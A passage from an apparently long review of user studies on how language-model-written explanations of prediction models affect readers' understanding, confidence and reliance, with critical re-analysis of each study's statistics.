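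That confidence may not have been deserved. The sample text attributes one patient's high level of the enzyme GGT to liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The data contain no information about drinking, and the patients with liver disease in the dataset had hepatitis C. A doctor would recognize the remark about alcohol as a guess, but a layperson could easily mistake it for a result from the model.

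Dwiyanti and colleagues conclude that the doctors could interpret the SHAP charts without extra context. In interviews, the doctors said text was harmless but wanted it short and focused. Yet their ratings rose by 0.65 points when generic text was added to the chart, and by a further 0.30 with the added context. These differences are very weak evidence because there were only two doctors, so if one of them changed an answer by one point, the average for that question would change by half a point.

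Experts may still want text, but what they need explained depends on whether they know the subject or the charts. A doctor already knows what the enzyme GGT is but may never have seen a SHAP chart, and a data scientist may have the opposite problem. The sample text mostly defines blood tests, which is useful to a patient but tedious for a doctor. One sentence on how to read the chart might help the doctor more. The software has separate settings for general readers and experts, but the paper's example uses the general one.

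### Rating the features themselves

Readers can also rate features directly, without any prediction to explain. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o proposed features that a language model could extract from documents. For messages from bank customers, one feature was whether the message mentions a card. 41 survey participants each read about one of five datasets and rated 20 proposed features for relevance to the prediction task, from 1 ("Not relevant") to 5 ("Relevant").

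Of the 100 features, 27 had an average relevance rating of at least 4, 50 scored between 3 and 4, 19 between 2 and 3, and four below 2. About eight people rated each feature, so the averages are rough, but most of the proposed features were sensible. Relevance is close to what Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues call "meaningful", and a language model that chooses the features can avoid many meaningless ones from the start.

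But a feature's values may not match its name, even when the name is relevant. Balek and colleagues also had Llama 2 judge the abstracts of research articles on features that Balek's team had chosen. Its grammar judgments correlated at only 0.14 with a grammar checker's results. Its accessibility ratings correlated at 0.115 with a standard index of reading difficulty, so the abstracts it rated more accessible were, if anything, slightly harder to read by that index. Someone shown only the names would probably consider both features relevant. The grammar judgments did match experts' grades of the articles more closely than the grammar checker's results did, so they captured something useful, though probably not grammar alone.

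## Studies that test what readers understand

Comprehension tests can catch misunderstandings that ratings miss, but their results depend heavily on how hard the questions are and whether readers can still see the text while answering.

The correct description of `MIN(assessments.PERCENTILE(score))` given earlier was "where the student's lowest score falls among all scores on all tests". A reader can look at that sentence to see whether the feature uses the lowest score or the average. It takes more thought to work out whether the feature's value changes for student C, who scored 60 and 80, if the 80 becomes a 90. It doesn't change, because C's lowest score is still 60 and that score's rank stays the same. A reader who gets this right can apply the description to a case it doesn't mention.

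Simulatability tests consist entirely of such cases. Readers predict what a model or feature will do, and researchers compare their accuracy with and without the explanation:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

In forward simulation, readers predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

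A test of understanding is stricter when participants take it without the explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants studied charts of time series with a heatmap marking the part that decided each classification, then classified new charts without the heatmap. The researchers also varied the heatmaps' overlap with the truth, from full down to 55%, to test whether a more accurate explanation teaches people more.

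Some tests that look objective still reward plausibility. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a test in which participants see three image classifiers make the same decisions on five images, with different explanations. Participants must pick the classifier that is most accurate on other images. But the researchers chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so participants could succeed by picking the most sensible-looking explanation.

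### Looking up answers and remembering them

An early and influential comprehension test used TalkToModel, a system that answers typed questions about a prediction model (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*). A language model only translates the question into a command. Other software runs the command and puts the results into a sentence template, so the language model can misread a question but can't invent a number in the reply.

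The researchers recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning specialists. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Participants could also answer "Could not determine", although both tools contained all the answers. The last column below combines the two before it:

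| Participants | Tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Health workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Specialists | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Specialists | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The median time per question also fell from 158.8 to 76.3 seconds. These are large gains in finding information. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for one patient, where finding the answer took several steps. With TalkToModel, they could type in the question and read the reply. Nobody tested what the health workers knew about the model after they closed the program.

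Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, removed the help before testing. Their 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals using an additive model and charts of its curves. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. During 16 practice predictions, one group could question an assistant based on a language model, and the other could read fixed answers to common questions.

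Participants then answered, without this help, eight questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it went wrong. They got about 48% of the first set right (guessing would give 20%) and about 33% of the second (guessing would give 17%). The two groups did equally well.

These results are preliminary and come from a small sample, and participants didn't use either form of help much, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the assistant. Everyone also had some written help, so the experiment can't show how much people would have learned from the charts alone. Still, it found no sign that people remember more when they can easily get answers from a language model.

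### Narratives against SHAP plots

The best-known comprehension test of language-model narratives comes from *Tell Me a Story!*, by David Martens and colleagues, who call their narratives XAIstories. To explain predictions about football awards, students' grades and credit risk, they gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of how SHAP works, the prediction and whether it was right, and a table of every feature's value and attribution. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covered only the most important features and ended with a summary.

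Martens and colleagues asked 66 laypeople to judge two narratives each by answering yes or no to "Do you think this story provides a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction?" They report that 93.2% of the answers were yes. The laypeople saw no SHAP plot to compare the narratives with. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as the share of cases in which people found narratives more convincing than the explanations alone, which the survey didn't measure. Of 36 data scientists, who did see the SHAP values, 77.8% answered yes. Five objected that the narratives made assumptions that might not be correct.

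In one survey, 82 people wrote their own explanations of why a model had misclassified a picture, then read GPT-4's. They judged GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time.

The paper's sample narrative about a loan wrongly describes the applicant as living "in their own house", but the table above it lists the applicant as renting.

#### Four questions about loan applicants

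For the comprehension test, 68 laypeople took the role of a bank employee and answered four questions about a credit model. Each person answered every question twice, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP plot:

| Question | Narrative | SHAP plot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes the reason for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50.0 points |
| How would a change in two features be likely to affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% | 16.2 points |
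| Which statement matches the narrative or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% | 5.9 points |
| What credit decision would you make? (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0 |

The largest gain was on the first question, which asked participants to choose the best summary. It is also the easiest to explain, because GPT-4 was told to end each narrative with a summary. Participants with a narrative could compare the options with its closing lines, while those with a plot had to put a summary together from a set of bars. The third question also asked people to match a statement to the narrative or plot they were given, and the small difference there could easily be due to chance.

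The second question is the closest to a simulatability test, because it concerns a hypothetical change. The 16-point gain is encouraging but uncertain. Martens and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, and the equivalent two-sided test gives about 0.06.

Participants couldn't answer the second question from SHAP values either, because the values don't show what would happen if a feature's value changed. Suppose a model penalizes loans of 12 to 24 months and no others. An 18-month loan would get a negative attribution, but making it a year longer or a year shorter would help the applicant equally. Participants who answered correctly may have relied on general knowledge, such as knowing that banks like customers with savings.

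The fourth question isn't a test of comprehension, since someone can understand a model and disagree with it.

Each question also involved a different applicant each time it was asked, so people couldn't answer from memory. But the paper doesn't mention swapping the applicants between narratives and plots. If the applicant in the narrative was an easier case, part of the difference is due to the applicant rather than the format.

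Participants took 10.6% longer with narratives than with plots. Each extra second had almost the same estimated effect on accuracy for narratives (0.00059) and plots (0.00061), though only the narrative estimate was statistically significant. That difference in significance is weak evidence for Martens and colleagues' claim that extra reading time improved answers with narratives but not with plots.

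#### Questions the explanation can't answer

People often fail to notice when an explanation doesn't contain the answer they want. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that approves credit card limits. They generally read the stated information correctly. But when they looked for something that wasn't there, they often made an assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from it. For example, they used the shape of a curve showing how one feature affects a prediction to judge that feature's importance. Giving them more explanations didn't reliably correct the mistake.

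Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people when an explanation can't support their conclusion and offers one that can. In an experiment with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognize unsupported conclusions. The researchers measured this ability separately from how well people understood the information they had.

Tests of narratives need the same distinction. A narrative reads like a complete account, so readers may be even less likely to notice what it leaves out. Adding the option "Can't tell from the explanation" to the question about changing two features would have shown how many participants knew the limits of SHAP.

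### A test with nearly perfect scores

High scores alone don't show that an explanation helped. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a web application that shows charts of what happens inside a language model, with text written by a second model. Eighteen computer science students used its three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Those with the least experience with language models averaged 95%, the intermediate group 98% and the most experienced 100%.

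Eidt and Feldhus found that students' scores did not correlate significantly with experience, and concluded that the system reduced barriers to understanding. But no comparison group saw the charts without the text, so the questions may simply have been easy. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context.

The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence too. With 18 people, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. When nearly all participants answer almost every question correctly, a test can't show much difference between novices and experts, even if there is one.

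### Writing phrases that activate a feature

A reader who understands a description of a learned feature should be able to tell which inputs will activate the feature. Boggust and colleagues tested this with 24 AI experts from their own organization. They compared descriptions written in ordinary prose with descriptions written in their structured language, in which `[:field time:]` stands for any time of day.

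They chose 12 features from GPT-2 small for which both descriptions were accurate. Each participant read three prose descriptions and three structured ones, all of different features. For each, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers ran the phrases through the model and calculated

$$\text{score} = \max(a_1, a_2, a_3) - a_{\text{near miss}},$$

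where *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are the activations on the three matching phrases. If these are 2, 9 and 6 and the near miss produces 1, the score is 8. If the near miss also produces 9, the score is 0, because the participant knew how to activate the feature but not where its limits were.

Participants did as well or better with the structured descriptions for 9 of the 12 features. If the formats were equally good, a result at least this favorable would occur about 7% of the time, or more often if ties count as successes. Each average comes from only about six people. Boggust and colleagues present the study mainly for its qualitative insight, and its individual cases are more informative than the overall count.

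One feature responded to variants of "expected to". Its prose description included a remark that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss because nobody in the sentence anticipates anything, but it strongly activated the feature. The participant had mistaken this remark about the phrase's usual meaning for a condition of activation. This is another reason to separate what a formula computes from guesses about why it matters.

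Another feature responded to times followed by "p.m." All the participants who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases. The prose description mentioned "p.m." too, but one reader took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m."

Prose did substantially better for two features. One responded only weakly to days of the week unless they appeared in a full sentence. Many people who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word, such as "Monday". The prose description, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases, which activated the feature more strongly. But it didn't state that a full sentence mattered, so these participants may have scored higher without understanding the feature any better.

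### Predicting a language model's answers

Language models can also explain their own answers. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but they could still help people predict what it will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 student volunteers. In each trial, participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. In a second phase, they could also see GPT-4's explanation.

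| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. It could also be due to practice, since the study had no control group that made its predictions twice without an explanation. Confidence rose far more. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model's behavior, but their results are stronger evidence that explanations make people feel able to anticipate it.

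The gain varied with the type of follow-up question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the follow-up added facts to the original question. When the follow-up changed a premise of the original, as in "If there were no king of France but a president instead", accuracy rose only from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% that guessing would give.

Participants' written reasons help explain the difference. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and did harm when they included a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to it. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

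#### Language models in place of readers

Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models as the readers, and the gains were much larger. Averaged over all conditions, accuracy rose by about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for GPT-4.1.

Part of this comes from the scoring. People had to guess every time, but the language models could decline, which counted as a wrong answer. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it could see GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, but the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

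People's accuracy rose only from 46% to 47% on follow-up questions written in the same way, far less than even the 16-point gain. The LLM judge's predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match 50% of the time. LLM judges are therefore poor substitutes for readers in this kind of test.

LLM judges can still help researchers compare explanations under controlled conditions. In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth examined models that answer questions about a passage. Software found the sentence that most influenced each answer. The explanation either quoted this sentence in a template, after the words "The model mainly relies on", or used GPT-4o mini to turn the selected evidence into more fluent prose. The template raised the judge's accuracy in predicting the model's other answers by 9.9 to 16.9 points,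 depending on the model, while the fluent version raised it by only 1.7 to 2.4. Similarly, Lukassen and colleagues found no significant gain when they gave LLM judges a narrative in addition to SHAP values.

The paper also tests whether an explanation conveys anything about the particular model. Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gains in the judge's accuracy, including 24.0 points for Llama 3 8B. But Llama's reasoning also improved the judge's predictions of *other* models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the questions, rather than information about Llama.

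The same problem affects tests with people. A reader can learn from a narrative about credit risk that unemployment makes loans riskier, but most credit models treat unemployment this way. To test whether the reader has learned about the specific model being described, researchers need cases in which it behaves unusually, as Kruschel and colleagues arranged with their bike-rental model.

### What the gains depend on

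The studies differ in what they compared and what they held constant, so their gains don't measure the same thing:

| Study | Compared with | Held constant | Could readers find the answer in front of them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Dashboard | Prediction model, people | Yes, after asking | +30 points for health workers |
| *Tell Me a Story!*, summary question | SHAP plot | People, type of question | Largely, in the closing summary | +50 points |
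| *Tell Me a Story!*, question about a change | SHAP plot | People, type of question | No | +16 points |
| Boggust and colleagues | Prose description | Features | Partly, by copying key words | As good or better for 9 of 12 features |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Fixed written answers | Prediction model, charts | Not from the assistant, which was gone | No difference |
| Hong and Roth, people | No explanation | Questions and answers | Sometimes | +2 points |

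The largest gains come from tests in which readers could look up the answer. The size of a gain also depends on how difficult the alternative was, and laypeople struggled with SHAP plots and dashboards, which left plenty of room for improvement. Because the tests differ in these ways, it is impossible to calculate how much of a gain comes from looking up the answer, but a 50-point gain on a question about a summary is no reason to expect a similar gain on a new case.

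A tool that halves retrieval time is still useful to a nurse, who can look up which measurement mattered most for a patient each time the question comes up. But a student who uses a feature's description to decide how to study has to apply it to future tests.

Hong and Roth's participants did best when an explanation stated a criterion that covered the new question, and GPT-4's explanations often didn't. Descriptions of engineered features may have an advantage here, because a formula applies to every case, so an exact description of it always states such a criterion. But students may not be able to use that criterion when the feature is a wavelet coefficient.

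## Experiments on decisions and reliance

An explanation improves decisions if people follow a model's good advice more often, or its bad advice less often, than they would without it. When a decision has only two options, the change in people's accuracy is

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = p\,\Delta r_{\text{right}} - (1-p)\,\Delta r_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Here *p* is the share of the model's predictions that are right, and the two Δ*r* terms are the changes in how often people follow right and wrong predictions. Suppose *p* is 0.7. If an explanation makes people follow every prediction 10 points more often, their accuracy rises by 4 points (7 − 3), even though they are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If they follow right predictions 3 points more often and wrong ones 7 points more often, their accuracy stays the same. Experiments therefore need to measure reliance on right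 and wrong predictions separately. Tang and Bosch's students scored higher with expert features largely because they accepted more predictions, both right and wrong.

### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 320 people recruited online. Half of them predicted whether students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether people in US census data earned more than the equivalent of $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also read an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

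For the extreme version, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One output described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

GPT-4o made the predictions itself, so there was no separate prediction model and no attributions to put into words. It was prompted to give its verdict and then explain it, but nothing ensured that the explanation reflected what had produced the verdict. Truss and colleagues point out this weakness of direct explanations in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* The experiment is therefore evidence about fluent arguments for a prediction, and only indirectly about narratives written from SHAP values.

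The example of the manager shows how these arguments can make errors harder to spot. She worked only 28 hours a week, which is a reason to doubt that she earned a high salary. According to the neutral explanation, bonuses and stock options could make up for the short hours. In the persuasive one, the short hours could imply a high hourly wage, and in the extreme one they were described as a strategic choice. A reader who noticed the short hours in the table would therefore find a reason in the text to discount them, whether or not GPT-4o's prediction was right.

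Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions (*p* = .44), but reliance, the share of predictions that participants followed, did (*p* = .03). Participants followed GPT-4o significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with a prediction alone, and the increase with a persuasive explanation was close to significant. Reliance fell back somewhat with the extreme version, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but neither pattern appeared.

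The experiment makes a large benefit to accuracy unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one, so the *p*-value of .44 doesn't prove that the explanations had no effect. If participants were right about 70% of the time, the margin of error for a difference between two conditions was roughly 3 percentage points.

The researchers also explored why greater reliance had not improved accuracy, even though GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would cancel much of the gain.

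Other exploratory results point the same way but are weaker. Of the 80 people in each condition, 24 were more accurate than GPT-4o when they saw only its prediction, 25 with neutral explanations, 18 with persuasive ones and 19 with extremely persuasive ones. If persuasion made no difference, a gap this large between the first two conditions and the last two would still occur about one time in eight. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen.

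### Five tasks for LLM judges

Lukassen and colleagues came closer to testing descriptions of engineered features, but without human readers. As in their earlier study, they forecast household electricity use, this time with a model that had nine engineered features: electricity use in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative from the SHAP values for each of 60 test weeks, using a method that had scored well for quality in the earlier study. The same two language models then made 2,730 judgments, having been told to answer as someone with a limited background in statistics.

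| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate how far off the forecast is, in four size ranges | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. Repeat task 1, with a placebo as a third condition | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| 3. Predict whether altered features would raise the forecast, lower it or barely change it | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Estimate the error for a new week after studying five earlier weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
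| 5a. Recognize a forecast from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5b. Recognize a forecast from abnormal data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The judges always saw the features and SHAP values in these comparisons, so the differences come from adding prose. In task 1, the researchers also gave the judges less information. Accuracy was 35.8% with only the features and the forecast, 38.3% with SHAP values as well, and 39.2% with the model's average errors instead of SHAP values. The placebo in task 2 was a narrative written for a different week. In task 4, the judges saw narratives only with the five earlier weeks, which tests whether they had learned anything they could apply to a new week.

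Only the fall in task 5b was statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the narratives inflate confidence without improving accuracy, and that the presence of text matters rather than its content. Their tables support only weaker versions of these claims.

#### Confidence

In task 1, average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.33 with the features alone to 3.81 with SHAP values and average errors, then to 3.92 with a narrative. The second increase was not significant (*p* = .62). Most of the gain therefore came from the SHAP values and average errors, and the narrative, which mostly restates them, added little.

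Task 2 repeated that last comparison, and this time the increase from 3.81 to 3.95 was significant (*p* = .002). With the placebo, confidence averaged 3.90, an increase that fell just short of significance (*p* = .051). Real and placebo narratives did not differ significantly (*p* = .12), but this doesn't show that they have the same effect. The results suggest that irrelevant text can make a judge slightly more confident.

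#### Accuracy

The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to establish that narratives are useless. In task 3, the 95% confidence interval for their effect on the odds of a right answer runs from a reduction of about a fifth to more than a doubling. Lukassen and colleagues would call an effect negligible only if at least 95% of the probability fell within a range equivalent to about 5 percentage points either side of zero. The highest share in the comparisons they tested in tasks 1 to 4 was 44.7%. The averages in tasks 2, 3 and 4 were also slightly better with narratives.

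The apparent loss in task 1 comes from the scoring. The researchers counted a judge's reply as wrong if it didn't follow the required format, which happened in about 16% of replies with a narrative and 11% without. Among the remaining replies, accuracy was almost the same, at 46.5% with a narrative and 46.7% without.

A more serious problem is that estimating the error may be nearly impossible. The forecast was off by 5% to 15%, the range labeled "medium", in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always answered "medium" would have scored 48.3%, better than any condition in tasks 1 and 2. The same strategy would have scored about 45% in task 4, better than either condition. "Medium" is a sensible answer because the model's average error is 20.6 kWh, about 12% of a typical forecast. How much the error in a particular week differs from that average depends on what the household did, which no explanation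 of the model could show. The prompt nevertheless told the judges not to default to a "safe" middle answer.

Task 3 is a fairer test because it asks about the model's behavior. Always answering "higher" would have scored 46.7%, so the judges showed some skill. With narratives, their confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy. Their most confident answers were right 71% of the time, versus 56% without narratives, though there were only 38 and 18 such answers.

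#### Abnormal data

For task 5, Lukassen and colleagues replaced the previous weeks' electricity use with extreme values, very low in the colder months and very high in the warmer ones. They reran the forecasting model and had the language models explain its new forecasts. The narratives described the new SHAP values as if nothing were wrong.

The fall from 30% to 15% is an average of two judges that performed very differently. DeepSeek-R1 recognized 55% of the abnormal cases without a narrative and 29% with one. GPT-4o recognized 5% without and 0.8% with, so it called nearly every forecast reliable either way and had almost no accuracy to lose. Both judges were highly confident when they were wrong.

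Lukassen and colleagues suggest that a coherent account of strange data makes the data seem sensible. But the judges may simply have believed reassurances in the narratives. The prompt for the narratives asked for a statement of how much confidence the reader could place in the forecast, and supplied the forecasting model's average errors on normal data. GPT-4o's narrative for one normal week ends with "You can reasonably trust the prediction" and a margin of 25 kWh, although the forecast was off by 33 kWh. The same prompt produced the narratives for abnormal weeks, which may have contained similar reassurances. If so, removing the request for a confidence statement might prevent some of the harm, which would be easy to test.

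### Whether LLM judges can stand in for readers

Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not direct evidence about people. The best evidence they cite for using LLM judges, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), is also limited. That study repeated a human experiment with seven language models as participants. In the original experiment, people read explanations from an app that predicted whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving or whether chemicals were safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's output for new cases, and stated how confident they were.

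The original researchers had compared two kinds of explanation on a familiar and an unfamiliar topic. The best two of seven language models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. Tossing a coin for each result would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and testing seven models makes such a match more likely, so the overall agreement is not impressive. Agreement was highest for predicting the app's output and lowest for confidence. On this evidence, LLM judges are least suited to the part of Lukassen and colleagues' argument that concerns confidence.

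Agreement usually improved when Bombassei De Bona and colleagues averaged several runs, and tended to be better when the language models had access to their earlier answers, as a person would remember theirs. The researchers warn that the original study may have been in the models' training data, and that their method cannot measure real trust.

Experiments that use language models in place of people could overestimate or underestimate the effect of explanations on people. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped language models predict another model's answers far more than they helped people. With SHAP narratives, the gap could easily be reversed. A language model can read a table of attributions even when prompted to act like a beginner, so prose that repeats the table adds little for it. A homeowner who can't read the table might learn much more from the prose, or might trust it more.

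LLM judges are still useful for finding problems before an experiment with people. If a judge gets worse at spotting bad data after reading a narrative, the narrative probably contains something misleading, and a developer can look for it. If the judge doesn't improve, the result is harder to interpret. Judges also can't show whether a busy reader would skim the text, lose interest or ask a colleague.

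### Conversations and longer answers

A conversation might help people more than a fixed text because they can ask about whatever they don't understand. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. Participants made their own decision first, then saw a model's prediction and could change their minds. The model was right 70% of the time.

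One group saw no explanation. A second could explore SHAP values and four other kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and a third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot. A fourth group used the scripted chatbot with added prompts encouraging them to compare their own reasons with the model's. The fifth could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which retrieved the explanations and put them into words.

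| Explanation | Accuracy | Agreed with the model | Switched when wrong and the model was right | Kept their answer when right and the model was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
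| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the model more, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. On average, no group was as accurate as the model alone. The fifth column shows why the extra agreement did not raise accuracy more. Without explanations, people who had answered correctly kept their answer more than half the time when the model's prediction was wrong. With the GPT-4 chatbot, they did so only 11% of the time, significantly less often than with no explanation or with the dashboard. Chatbot users also spent almost three times as long on the study as people without explanations.

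As one objective measure of understanding, He and colleagues asked participants to name the three features that mattered most to their decisions and compared these with the model's SHAP values. The GPT-4 group's answers matched significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. The researchers suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand something better than they do. This fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. They also report that the scripted chat improved understanding slightly, but its advantage over the dashboard was not significant.

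The 11% warrants some caution. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions and had often already made the same mistake, so the figure reflects very few decisions per person. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the rest of the experiment.

People can become more confident in an answer just because it is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer to a question was right. In one part of the study, some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others came with a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, or only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

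People were more confident in answers after longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, where 0.50 is chance. The explanations were about general-knowledge and exam questions, not features, but the result is a problem for any system that adds detail to seem more helpful. It also complicates comparisons between a narrative and a bare prediction, because part of any gain in confidence may come from the narrative's length.

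### Where text helped doctors

Professionals may use explanations better because they know enough to check them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with doctors in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. Each of 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis as a short answer, a list of five possibilities with a brief argument for each, or a step-by-step explanation.

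| Help from GPT-4 | GPT-4's accuracy | Average length | Gain over radiologists working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 63 words | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 209 words | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 189 words | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Only the step-by-step explanation produced a significant gain, and it beat the short answer by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). The list was slightly longer but helped much less, so the benefit can't come from length alone. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps help doctors find and correct GPT-4's errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, warns that short answers and unexplained lists can create misplaced confidence.

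This is the best evidence that text can improve professional decisions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. The three kinds of help came from different prompts, and GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was right for one more patient in 20 than its short answer. If radiologists had copied every diagnosis, that patient would account for 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage over the short answer. Radiologists also gained more from the kinds of help in which GPT-4's main diagnosis was more accurate. When the researchers adjusted for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the short answer was about the same size but no longer statistically significant (7.0 points, *p* = .081). A cleaner test would give every radiologist the same diagnosis and vary only the explanation.

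*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested less specialized readers, 85 doctors and medical students who each examined 80 chest X-rays. A computer system suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap of the relevant area, or with both. The written explanation led to significant over-reliance on the suggestions. Adding the heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format, perhaps because readers could compare the words with a place on the image.

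Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. The effect depended on whether the explanation and the suggestion were right:

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wrong | Readers notice the error more easily | Readers are more likely to accept the error |
| Suggestion right | Readers are more likely to doubt it | Readers are more likely to accept it |

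A correct explanation can therefore make a decision worse. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave a highly rated explanation, which misled participants into agreeing. Similarly, with engineered features, an explanation could describe a student's test scores and study habits accurately even though the prediction that the student will fail is wrong. Comparing the explanation with its source would reveal no error, and the explanation might make the prediction more convincing to the reader.

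The results of the two medical experiments seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show that specialists benefit from text and others don't. Kayser and colleagues used a system that had learned to write from radiology reports rather than GPT-4, and they had participants judge a single suggested finding rather than name a diagnosis. Still, it is reasonable to expect text to help most when readers can check it. A radiologist can check the scan for a described mass, while someone who reads that a stranger probably has stock options has no similar evidence to look at.

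### Ways to reduce over-reliance

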